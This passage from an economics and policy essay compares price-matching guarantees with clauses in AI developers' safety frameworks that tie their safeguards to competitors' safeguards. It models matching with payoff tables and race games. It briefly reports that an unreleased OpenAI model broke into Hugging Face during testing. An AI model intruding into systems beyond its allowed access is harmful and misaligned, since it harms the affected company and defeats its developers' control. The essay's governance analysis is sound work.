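The laboratory sellers raised their prices to nearly the collusive level, while the increases in shops were mostly a few percent. Part of the difference may arise because experimenters can assign guarantees to some markets and not others, while shops choose when to offer them. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Competitive Price-Matching Guarantees* points out that shops often adopt guarantees when competition is intensifying, and that many cut their prices at the same time.

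Comparing prices before and after a shop adopts a guarantee can hide an anticompetitive effect. Suppose a shop charges $60 when a discount chain opens nearby. Without a guarantee it would cut its price to $50, but with one it cuts it only to $54. The comparison would show a $6 drop, although the guarantee kept the price $4 higher. It can also overstate how much guarantees raise prices if shops offer them when they are about to raise prices anyway.

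Advertised prices can overstate what customers pay. If a shop raises its posted price from $50 to $60 and 30 percent of its customers claim a match at $50, customers pay $57 on average. A study of posted prices would record a 20 percent increase, even though customers paid only 14 percent more on average. This could affect the results for Newegg, whose customers could claim refunds, but it matters less for Zhuo's results, because Amazon customers had no match to claim.

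The number of customers who claim a match also affects how well a guarantee discourages price cuts. Robbiano (2025) notes in *Price–matching Guarantees in the Age of Algorithms* that in studies of online guarantees, only a price-conscious minority claimed refunds. Say two shops each sell 100 units at $60 with a unit cost of $20, and one cuts its price to $55. Twenty of the other shop's customers notice. If ten claim a match and ten switch, the shop that cut its price earns $3,850, less than the $4,000 it earned before. If only five claim a match and 15 switch, it earns $4,025, more than it earned before the cut.

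### Matching by software

Software can match prices without waiting for a customer to claim the lower price. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms were helping to set prices for about a third of Amazon's 1,600 best-selling products. By 2018, prices on Amazon reportedly changed every ten minutes on average.

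The simplest pricing programs follow a fixed rule, such as charging whatever the cheapest competitor charges. Cary Deck and Bart Wilson published an experiment on automated pricing rules in 2003. The faster a rival matches a price cut, the less the seller gains from making it. In the earlier market with identical products, a seller that cut its price by $1 gained until its rival matched the cut, and its losses after that took 1,598 times as long as the delay to cancel the gain. That is more than four years if the rival takes a day to match, and about 11 days if it takes ten minutes.

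Matching by software costs the seller more than a guarantee does, because every customer gets the lower posted price, not only those who ask. The seller has also made no promise, so it can turn off the software whenever matching becomes too expensive, and a rival has to learn from experience that the seller will match.

Other fixed rules push prices down. If two sellers each set their software to charge one cent less than the other, and one of them changes its price every ten minutes, the price will fall from $60 to the $20 unit cost in about four weeks. The effect of automatic pricing therefore depends on the rule that sellers choose. Bichler and colleagues mention a UK investigation that found a cartel of online poster sellers had used simple pricing algorithms to carry out an explicit agreement on their Amazon prices.

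Learning algorithms, by contrast, have no instruction to match prices. They try different prices, record the profits and gradually shift toward the prices that have earned more. Economists call it algorithmic collusion when such programs arrive at prices above the competitive level without being programmed to do so.

In a widely cited 2020 simulation, Calvano and colleagues found that sellers using a method called Q-learning could end up charging such prices. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of how well each action pays off in each situation. Others have disputed how far this result applies to real markets. Bichler and colleagues describe one study in which the collusion disappeared when the programs experimented enough with other prices, and another in which it broke down when programs trained in one environment competed in a different one. They also see little evidence that many sellers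 use Q-learning to set prices.

The best-known field evidence again comes from German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that in local markets with only two stations, margins rose 28 percent when both adopted pricing software. Margins didn't rise at stations without local competitors, so better pricing alone doesn't explain the increase. Assad and colleagues take this as evidence that the software learned to collude. But a fixed rule that reliably matched price cuts could also raise margins, so we can't tell from the increase alone which kind of software caused it.

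There is much less evidence about guarantees and pricing software together. Robbiano's 2025 paper, which had not been peer reviewed, models sellers that watch each other's prices in real time. He concludes that guarantees support collusion when sellers have the same costs, and let sellers charge different customers different prices when their costs differ. He would require automatic refunds rather than ban the guarantees.

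His conclusion about collusion is not well supported. In his model, any price cut makes all sellers charge only their costs forever. Patient sellers would keep prices high to avoid that even without guarantees, so the high prices come mostly from this threat. The paper also contains an algebraic mistake in deriving the condition for sellers to keep to the high price. As written, the condition becomes harder to meet the more sellers care about future profits, when it should become easier. His simulations use the same model, so they aren't independent evidence about real shops.

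### How strong the evidence is

Price-matching guarantees can raise prices. Laboratory experiments provide strong evidence of this when sellers have equal costs and matching is certain, with prices coming close to the collusive level. When costs differ, the effect is smaller and less reliable.

Field studies provide moderately strong evidence that some guarantees raise prices modestly. Estimates range from about 1 percent for German petrol to about 10 percent for tires. By comparison, the increase from $40 to $60 in the earlier example would be 50 percent. Sellers in all of these markets chose whether and when to offer the guarantees, so these studies lack the advantage of studying a rule imposed by law, as the Medicaid best-price rule was on drug companies.

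It is less certain that the guarantees raise prices by discouraging rivals from undercutting. Zhuo's study supports this explanation most directly, because the prices that rose were those of a seller without a guarantee. The German study gives some support to the related idea that a guarantee can help sellers start raising prices together. Newegg's higher prices seem to have another cause, and in nearly half of the tire pairs the guarantee could not have been keeping the other shop's price high.

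A price-matching guarantee is most likely to keep prices high if sellers have similar costs, the match covers what customers actually pay, and customers can get it with little or no effort. The evidence gives little reason to expect that a promise to beat competitors' advertised prices will keep prices high, and in Coventry such a promise seems to have lowered them.

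## What AI developers' clauses about competitors say

A shop that gives a price-matching guarantee settles in advance what triggers a match, which rival is the benchmark, which way its price will move, how far it will move, and whether the shop has a choice. When a customer proves that a rival charges less, the shop must lower its price to that rival's. A rival thinking of undercutting the shop can therefore predict its response fairly well.

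AI developers' clauses about competitors differ from this on most of the five points. Developers put these clauses in their own safety frameworks and have already rewritten several of them.

### Six of thirteen frameworks

Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, found that six of thirteen developers' frameworks refer to competitors' models: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The other seven developers were Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia and Shanghai AI Lab.

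Some of the six references are indirect. Amazon asks whether a model would give dangerous users a material advantage over existing tools and publicly available research, which might include other companies' models. Microsoft makes a similar comparison and explicitly includes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Under Meta's framework, a model reaches the critical risk threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without that particular model. If Meta built the only model that could help a small group make a biological weapon, that model would cross the threshold. But if a rival had released an equally capable model a week earlier, Meta's model might not cross it, despite being just as dangerous. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies this test in practice.

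All three frameworks focus mainly on what other models can do, and much less on how well their developers protect them. A rival couldn't tell from these frameworks how Meta, Microsoft or Amazon would react if it weakened its own safeguards. The clauses of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are more informative.

### OpenAI may match down, but only part of the way

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had no provision about competitors' safeguards. OpenAI added one in April 2025, under the heading "Marginal risk".

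OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model with High capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and one with Critical capability could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI commits to having safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk at each level. If another leading developer builds or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires of itself in that area.

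Before it does so, OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that the other developer has done this and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, and OpenAI and a rival both score 80. The rival then cuts its safeguards to 50. OpenAI could respond by choosing any level from 51 to 80, provided the overall risk didn't meaningfully increase. It could not go down to 50, so the rival would always keep some of the advantage it gained from the cut.

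Shell's guarantee in Germany had a similar gap, because it let other petrol stations undercut Shell by up to 2 cents a liter. Everyone knew the size of that gap, but OpenAI has not said how much more protective it would stay than its rival.

The condition about overall risk might prevent a match. If a small developer with few users weakened its safeguards, OpenAI might be unable to do the same without exposing many more people to harm. The small developer would then have little reason to expect a match.

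Even when OpenAI meets every condition, it doesn't have to lower its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Rivals would at least learn from the public announcement that OpenAI had matched them, but only once it had decided to, whereas a shop advertises its price-matching guarantee before anyone has cut a price.

When OpenAI's advisory group judges whether the safeguards planned for a model are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, including public evidence of how well they are protected. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore lead the group to accept weaker ones from the start, without OpenAI formally lowering a requirement. The conditions in the marginal-risk clause, such as staying more protective than the rival, apply only to a formal adjustment. The rival's influence would be less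 visible than in a formal adjustment, but OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning about major deployments, so outsiders might still learn that the comparison had played a part.

The clause may not last. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework on August 18. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

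OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by the end of November 2026. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as Critical under the existing framework and linked to the company's April 2025 announcement. On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new reviews at each stage of a model's development. Neither the September nor the November announcement settles whether the new framework will keep the marginal-risk clause.

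OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. One of its models seems to have reached that level before the update. OpenAI had not promised to update the framework first, but this gives rivals some reason to be cautious about relying on the details of such documents.

### Google DeepMind and measures that need the whole field

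Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, did not mention competitors' safeguards. In the second version, published in February 2025, DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. DeepMind removed that line in September 2025, according to Williams and colleagues, but kept two narrower statements.

One clause concerns security against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. DeepMind may adjust its recommended security levels if a model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. A thief has little reason to steal DeepMind's model if anyone can download an equally capable one.

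The other statement is more general. DeepMind believes that certain measures lose much of their social value unless the whole industry applies them to its most capable models, and that its own use of them would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. For example, if nine of ten developers guard their models well and the tenth guards an equally dangerous one badly, a thief can steal from the tenth.

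A competitor might infer from this that DeepMind would abandon a measure if others did, but it can rely on that inference only while everyone else still applies the measure. Once one of ten competitors has dropped it, the other nine can no longer be sure that keeping it will persuade DeepMind to keep it too. By DeepMind's reasoning, the measure has already lost much of its value, so it would matter little if one of the nine also dropped it. A price-matching guarantee doesn't have this weakness, because each new price cut triggers a new match.

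DeepMind also did not commit to lowering its security, and set no limit on how far it might lower it. European rules may restrict such adjustments. Williams and colleagues think the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI probably allows developers to compare their security with that of openly available models. They are less sure whether it allows the same comparison for other safeguards.

### What Anthropic allowed itself before 2026

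Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The policy gave the example of a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI could help defend against it. Anthropic would have consulted governments before acting. A competitor's release of a model with weaker safeguards would not alone have met this test.

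Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. Under the new wording, Anthropic "might decide to lower" the safeguards it required of itself if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. This wording remained in the policy until February 2026.

Anthropic's clause was in some ways a stronger threat than OpenAI's, although it said only that Anthropic "might" respond, which committed the company to nothing. Anthropic could respond before its competitor had finished the dangerous model, and it didn't promise to stay more protective than the competitor. In the example above, it could have gone from 80 down to 50 and left the competitor without an advantage.

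Anthropic promised that if it did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. A shop that matches a price doesn't normally lobby for a law against low prices, but under this promise a developer that cut its safeguards could have faced new regulation as well as matching cuts by Anthropic.

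### Anthropic's three scenarios

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and replaced this permission with commitments that depend on what competitors do. The current wording, in Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, effective July 8, describes three scenarios.

Two of the scenarios concern only "highly capable" models. Anthropic uses this term for models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also qualifies if Anthropic sees or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automated research has plausibly helped cause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing in November 2026 that AI might be capable of building its own successor "in the near future". These scenarios may therefore soon matter in practice,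 if they don't already.

In the scenario called "Anthropic in the lead", Anthropic has or is about to develop a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will develop one soon. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and release until it has one. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

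A competitor can end this commitment by catching up, even if its own safeguards are excellent. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's estimate that leading US companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic could find it hard to show that no competitor will soon have a similar model.

The scenario in which competitors have strong safety measures comes closer to matching. It applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay its own models until it can. The policy doesn't specify what "overall" means if one competitor is much more careful than another.

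Suppose Anthropic has two such competitors. If both have strong safeguards, Anthropic has to be at least as careful. If one makes deep cuts to its safeguards, this commitment no longer applies, whatever the other does. Anthropic doesn't have to make the same cuts, but it has one less reason not to.

As with DeepMind's statement, a single careless developer can make everyone else's conduct irrelevant. Tech Trenches made this objection in June to Anthropic's separate pledge to slow down if every rival did. It predicted that Anthropic would never have to keep the pledge, because one of the rivals would never slow down.

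The "General upleveling" scenario doesn't depend on how capable the models are. It applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that at least one competitor has a significantly better safeguard than its own equivalent, and if Anthropic could introduce that safeguard at a comparable or lower cost. Anthropic would then have to make a significant effort to do at least as well, but it would not necessarily delay a model in the meantime. If a measure cost the competitor $10 million but would cost Anthropic $30 million, Anthropic would not have to match it.

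A promise to match competitors' improvements could still be useful. In Salop's example, Ethyl loses by raising its price alone but gains if DuPont follows. Similarly, a developer considering an expensive safeguard has less to lose if it expects competitors to adopt the safeguard too. In Sweezy's model, sellers follow their rivals' price cuts but not their price increases. Anthropic has promised roughly the opposite, since it would follow competitors that strengthen their safeguards but not those that weaken them.

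For the same reason, "General upleveling" does little to discourage developers from weakening their safeguards. A developer that does so loses nothing under it, except perhaps the chance that Anthropic will copy its next improvement.

### What happens to matching down under the new policy

The case most like a price cut is one in which a competitor weakens the safeguards on a dangerous model and Anthropic has to decide whether to follow. None of the three scenarios covers this case, but Anthropic addresses it in its rules for the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months.

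If Anthropic decides that the industry is creating a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly by the risk that competitors already pose, the report must describe how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what benefits it sees in continuing. The report must also describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the policy, must both approve the report. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it themselves.

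A competitor's weak safeguards can therefore still influence what Anthropic does. The 2025 wording let Anthropic lower specific safeguards, while the new rules let it develop or release a model it might otherwise have held back. The effect on a competitor could be similar, since either would bring Anthropic's model to market sooner.

But Anthropic also has plans that don't depend on competitors. For instance, it intends to maintain or improve its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. If it keeps to these plans, it can lower its safeguards to match a competitor's only as far as the plans allow.

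According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized version 3 for abandoning Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. This is a fair description of the change in the formal commitments, but Anthropic may still slow down alone. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it. By late October it had decided to postpone training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei described this as a voluntary step that no incident had prompted. A deterrent has to be predictable, though, and competitors can't count on such decisions in advance.

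Version 3.4 appears to be the latest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists recent changes to the policy, none of which concerns Appendix A. Anthropic issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, most with only small changes. The board can approve a new version without advance notice, as long as Anthropic publishes it by the day it takes effect. A shop can also withdraw its price-matching guarantee, but it usually still owes a refund to customers who bought under it.

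### Do developers claim that the clauses deter rivals?

In this wording, none of the three developers describes its response to weak safeguards as a way to discourage rivals from weakening theirs. OpenAI justifies its response by marginal risk, as Anthropic did before 2026. Williams and colleagues dispute this reasoning, partly because more people would be using poorly protected models.

They also point out that other industries rarely measure risk against a competitor. European transport regulation does have a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing one, but this pushes standards up. They find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

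Anthropic now emphasizes a collective action problem, in which each developer's best choice depends on what the others do. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. This argument implies that holding firm can do harm, whereas the marginal-risk argument implies only that it does little good.

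Losing ground to competitors is a more obvious reason to match down, but Williams and colleagues found that none of the frameworks explicitly gave it. Developers have been more open about it elsewhere. In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, quoted by Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that all developers be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going beyond each new level of capability, so that cautious companies would not end up worse off commercially. The Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна describes the proposal in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*.

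Both companies mention avoiding a "race to the bottom", which is the closest they come to a claim about deterrence. OpenAI gives this as its reason for staying more protective than the competitor it matches, so it seems to think that lowering its safeguards to match a competitor's could start a race. A company that wanted to deter cuts would instead have reason to promise a full match, because that would leave a rival with less to gain from cutting.

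Anthropic writes that commitments like those in Appendix A may help avoid an "inadvertent" race if other developers also prioritize safety and show that they do. Such commitments would work more like reassurance than a threat. A developer might weaken its safeguards because it wrongly believes its competitors are weakening theirs, and clear evidence that they aren't would remove that reason.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which competitors copy good practices because employees and customers want them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own strategy, and the pressure he describes comes from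 the job market and doesn't depend on any clause about competitors.

Both companies also want outside rules. Amodei proposes legislation. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI called for an international standard in September, partly to solve collective action problems. Neither company seems to expect the existing clauses alone to keep safeguards strong.

A clause can deter rivals even if the developer that wrote it didn't intend it to. But shops advertise their guarantees in a few words, whereas a rival AI developer would have to infer this threat from documents written for another purpose.

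### The clauses compared with a shop's guarantee

The table compares the main clauses with an ordinary price-matching guarantee. A shop's guarantee obliges it to lower its price to match a competitor's. By contrast, the clauses that let a developer lower its safeguards are all optional, and the only obligations are to raise safeguards or keep them high. Competitors can therefore choose whether to match a developer that weakens its safeguards.

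| Clause | What triggers it | Benchmark | Direction | How far | Must or may |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shop's price-matching guarantee** | A customer shows a lower price | The cheaper rival | Down | To the rival's price | Must |
| **OpenAI, April 2025** | A confirmed case of a rival with a High or Critical model and no comparable safeguards | That rival | Down | Must stay more protective than the rival | May |
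| **Google DeepMind, September 2025 (security)** | Its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security | Those public models | Down, by implication | No stated limit | May |
| **Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026** | A rival passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards, posing a serious risk | That rival | Down | No stated limit | May |
| **Anthropic, July 2026: in the lead** | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry | Up, or stay high | Until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Must, while it has a significant lead |
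| **Anthropic, July 2026: competitors have strong measures** | Strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models contain catastrophic risk | Those competitors together | Up, or stay high | At least their overall level | Must, with delays if needed |
| **Anthropic, July 2026: one competitor has a better measure** | Strong evidence of a significantly better measure at a comparable or lower cost | That competitor | Up | At least as good as the competitor's measure | Must make a significant effort, but need not delay |

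## What level of safeguards full matching would sustain

The clauses that let a developer lower its safeguards are optional, so a rival can't count on a match. Suppose instead that each of two developers could count on the other to see every cut in its safeguards and match it at once and in full. A small model gives some idea of how strong their safeguards would be. Its numbers are only illustrative, and the results depend on them.

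### Two developers who match every cut

Let sᵢ be the strength of developer i's safeguards and sⱼ the strength of its rival's. Developer i's payoff is:

h(sᵢ + sⱼ) − r(sᵢ − sⱼ) − k·sᵢ²/2

The first term is protection that the developers share. A disaster involving either company's model could lead to lawsuits, bans and public anger against both, so each gains h from every unit of safeguards, whichever company provides it. The second term is the business a developer loses by being more careful than its rival, which is r for each unit of difference. The third is the cost of the safeguards, which rises faster than their strength because a developer will take the cheapest measures first. In this example, h is 1, r is 0.5 and k is 10.

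A developer acting alone gains 1 in protection from an extra unit of safeguards and loses 0.5 in business, a net gain of 0.5 before the cost of the unit itself. That cost is 10 times the level of safeguards the developer has already reached, so it stops adding safeguards at a level of 0.05, whatever its rival does. The table gives its payoffs at that level and at 0.2.

| | Rival at 0.2 | Rival at 0.05 |
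|---|---|---|
| **Developer at 0.2** | 0.2 | −0.025 |
| **Developer at 0.05** | 0.3125 | 0.0875 |

This is the same prisoner's dilemma that Ethyl and DuPont faced. Both developers end up with safeguards at 0.05 and earn 0.0875, although each would have earned 0.2 if both had kept stronger safeguards.

Now suppose both rivals have safeguards at 0.2 and one considers cutting to 0.05. If the other stays at 0.2, the cut raises its payoff from 0.2 to 0.3125. If the other matches the cut, its payoff falls to 0.0875, so it keeps its safeguards at 0.2.

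Under matching, a developer that cuts its safeguards no longer gains on its rival, so r drops out of the calculation. That change alone would raise each developer's preferred level from 0.05 to 0.1. A matched cut also removes some of the rival's safeguards, which were protecting the developer that cut first. That developer now loses 2 in protection for each unit it cuts, instead of 1, which raises the level that matching can sustain to 0.2.

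Close to 0.2, the deterrent is as weak as the fifty-cent loss in the pricing example. A matched cut from 0.2 to 0.19 lowers the developer's payoff by 0.0005, while an unmatched one raises it by 0.0145, or 29 times as much. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that every cut is matched.

The level of safeguards that full matching can sustain doesn't depend on r, so matching raises safeguards more when competition is fiercer. If competition were twice as fierce, with r at 1, each developer acting alone would have no safeguards, but full matching could still hold both at 0.2.

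Matching can also leave developers stuck below 0.2. If they follow each other's cuts but not each other's increases, any common level from 0.05 to 0.2 can persist. At 0.1, for instance, each earns 0.15. A cut would lower both payoffs, and a developer that raised its level to 0.2 alone would earn only 0.05. Levels above 0.2 don't last, because either developer can raise both payoffs by cutting to 0.2 and letting the other follow. From 0.3, this would raise each payoff from 0.15 to 0.2.

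If the developers have different costs, the less willing one decides the level. Say safeguards cost one of them twice as much, so its k is 20 and its best common level is 0.1. It will cut from 0.2 to 0.1 even if it is certain the other will match, since this raises its payoff from 0 to 0.1. The other developer would prefer to stay at 0.2 but can't keep the common level there by itself. A seller with low costs brings down the common price in the same way.

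### The level the public would choose

So far the model has included only the developers. Suppose each unit of a developer's safeguards also gives outsiders protection worth 6 to them. The best common level for developers and outsiders together is then 0.8.

| Common level | Payoff to each developer | Benefit to outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.05 (no matching)** | 0.0875 | 0.6 | 0.775 |
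| **0.2 (best under full matching)** | 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| **0.8 (best for everyone)** | −1.6 | 9.6 | 6.4 |

Full matching achieves a little over a third of the possible gain. It can't achieve the rest, because at a safeguard level of 0.8 both developers would prefer that one of them cut its safeguards and the other match the cut.

Perfect price matching does the most harm because the price sellers jointly prefer is too high for the public. The level of safeguards that AI developers jointly prefer is too low for the public, though it is better than what they would choose separately.

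How far matching falls short of the best level for everyone depends on the outsiders' stake, which nobody knows how to measure well. If that stake were 0.5 instead of 6, the best level would be 0.25 and matching would come close to it. A large stake seems more realistic for severe harms. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes the risks as catastrophic, diffuse and borne largely by people who are not party to any transaction with the developers.

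### Getting to a higher level

Matching down can keep safeguards at 0.2 once they are there, but the developers in the example start at 0.05. If one moves to 0.2 and the other stays at 0.05, the first mover's payoff falls from 0.0875 to −0.025. If the other has promised to match up, both reach 0.2 and the first mover's payoff rises to 0.2.

A promise to match increases in safeguards does not prevent later cuts. A developer at 0.2 can drop back to 0.05 and earn 0.3125 for as long as its rival stays at 0.2. The table shows how much a developer gains or loses by moving first in each direction.

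| What the rival matches | Raising from 0.05 to 0.2 | Cutting from 0.2 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | −0.1125 | +0.1125 |
| **Increases only** | +0.1125 | +0.1125 |
| **Cuts only** | −0.1125 | −0.1125 |
| **Both** | +0.1125 | −0.1125 |

Only a rival that matches in both directions gives a developer reason to raise its safeguards and keep them there. In its current policy, Anthropic mostly promises what the second row describes. Its clause on competitors with strong measures is closer to the fourth row, because that commitment lapses if one of those competitors makes deep cuts. However, Anthropic has not said it would lower its own safeguards to match.

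Developers can also avoid the first mover's loss by agreeing to move together. Felstead quotes a 2026 essay in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Such an offer doesn't require any developer to go first, but the essay acknowledges that someone still has to settle what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months, but none did. Felstead thinks this was because no company could be confident the others would follow, although some may not have wanted to pause under any conditions.

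Companies sometimes match a rival's stronger safeguards without a clause requiring it. In September 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, and both companies were under heavy public pressure after the Hugging Face breach.

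The analysis so far assumes that careful developers lose business. Amodei's "Race to the Top" assumes instead that customers and recruits reward good practices, which would make r negative. Matching improvements could then lower safeguards. If r were −2, each developer acting alone would choose safeguards of 0.3, partly to win customers from the other. If each immediately matched the other's improvements, an improvement would win no customers, and neither would want to go above 0.2.

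A developer that competes on safety has less reason to invest in a safeguard that its rival will copy immediately, just as a store has less reason to cut a price that its rival will match immediately. Whether Anthropic's promise to copy better safeguards helps or hurts therefore depends partly on whether safety wins or loses business. But copying a safeguard takes time, so the first developer would keep some of the reward.

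### An exemption for one customer

Under a most-favored-customer clause for safeguards, a developer that exempted one customer from a restriction would have to exempt all of them. Suppose a developer filters questions about dangerous biology, and a drug company offers $5 million a year for a version without the filter. If the developer has 2,000 other business customers, and removing the filter would cost it $10,000 per customer in extra monitoring and legal risk, extending the exemption to them would cost $20 million, so the developer would turn the drug company down.

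Such a clause would discourage the developer from quietly exempting large customers from safeguards, much as Salop's contemporaneous clauses discourage selective discounts. Extending a price cut to every customer is harmless, but if the developer granted an exemption anyway, every customer would have a contractual right to an unfiltered model, which could give dangerous help to anyone with an account.

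Anthropic, by contrast, gives trusted users exemptions from its classifier guards, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. A policy change in October 2024 also let it use access controls and monitoring to protect models offered to sufficiently trusted users. General-access models still had to withstand intensive attempts by testers to break their safeguards. Varying safeguards by user seems sensible, since a vaccine laboratory may need answers that an anonymous user should not get. A uniform rule would force the developer to either refuse the laboratory or exempt everyone.

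A developer might have given a large customer this kind of most-favored-customer clause in a contract that outsiders would not see. The published exemptions for trusted users show that at least one major developer wants to be free to treat customers differently.

A retroactive clause would be safer for the public, because it would entitle existing customers to money instead of the same exemption. In the model, a developer that had to pay 1.5 for each unit of safeguards it cut would stay at 0.2, even if its rival had no clause and stayed at 0.05. If it had to pay 7.5, it would stay at 0.8. Matching could never do that, because it relies on the developer's own preference for a higher common level.

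Developers have no obvious reason to accept the clause voluntarily. In Cooper's model, a seller profits from binding itself because its rival responds by charging more. In this model, the rival's best choice remains 0.05, so a developer that bound itself to 0.2 would earn −0.025 while its rival earned 0.3125. A legislature could impose the payments, as Congress imposed the Medicaid best-price rule on drug companies.

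### Models of an AI race

The example treats AI development as a business that goes on indefinitely, but researchers have more often modeled it as a race with a finish line. In the best-known model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions wins. The winner's level of precautions is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

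A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 minus its "enmity" if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity measures how much the team minds losing to that other team.

Suppose there are two teams, the leader's skill is 0.1 higher, enmity is 0.5, and both teams know this. If the leader took full precautions, the other team could win by choosing precautions just under 0.9. That would be worth almost 0.9 to it, compared with 0.5 for letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to cut its own precautions to 0.2, where the other team no longer gains by overtaking it. To win from there, the other team would have to go down to 0.1, which is worth 0.1, the same as letting the leader win. So the leader wins, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

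With full matching, the leader would match every cut the other team made to its precautions, so the other team could never get ahead by being careless. Both teams would then prefer full precautions, which would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the other team.

Matching achieves far more in this race than in the earlier example because the two models assume different drawbacks to precautions. In the race, the only drawback is that precautions slow a team relative to the others, and matching removes it completely. In the earlier example, safeguards also take money and effort that a developer would rather save even if its rival saved just as much. Real safeguards have both drawbacks. Delaying a release mostly puts a developer behind its rivals. Security staff and computing power for monitoring largely take money and effort that matching doesn't give back, so developers may stop well short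 of what the public needs even if matching works perfectly.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that enmity and additional teams can make a disaster more likely. To their surprise, so can teams knowing more about each other's capabilities. This is a problem for matching, which requires developers to know about each other's safeguards. An inspection thorough enough to reveal safeguards may also reveal capabilities. An inspector who reported only on safeguards would avoid part of this problem.

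*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield (2019), analyzes the race as a collective action problem without a winner-take-all prize. Two of the conditions they list as favorable to cooperation correspond closely to the two kinds of matching: matching up helps to ensure that a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't, and matching down that it gains little by failing to cooperate when the others do. They also list trust between companies, which a matching clause doesn't create by itself.

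This work explains why developers might cut safeguards, but it doesn't measure how real developers respond to each other or establish how strong the temptation is.

### When parallel clauses become an agreement

A developer that promises to delay a model until its safeguards match a rival's is making a product's release depend on what a competitor does. Competition authorities are suspicious of such promises when competitors make them to one another. But under section 1 of the Sherman Act, a plaintiff has to prove some kind of agreement.

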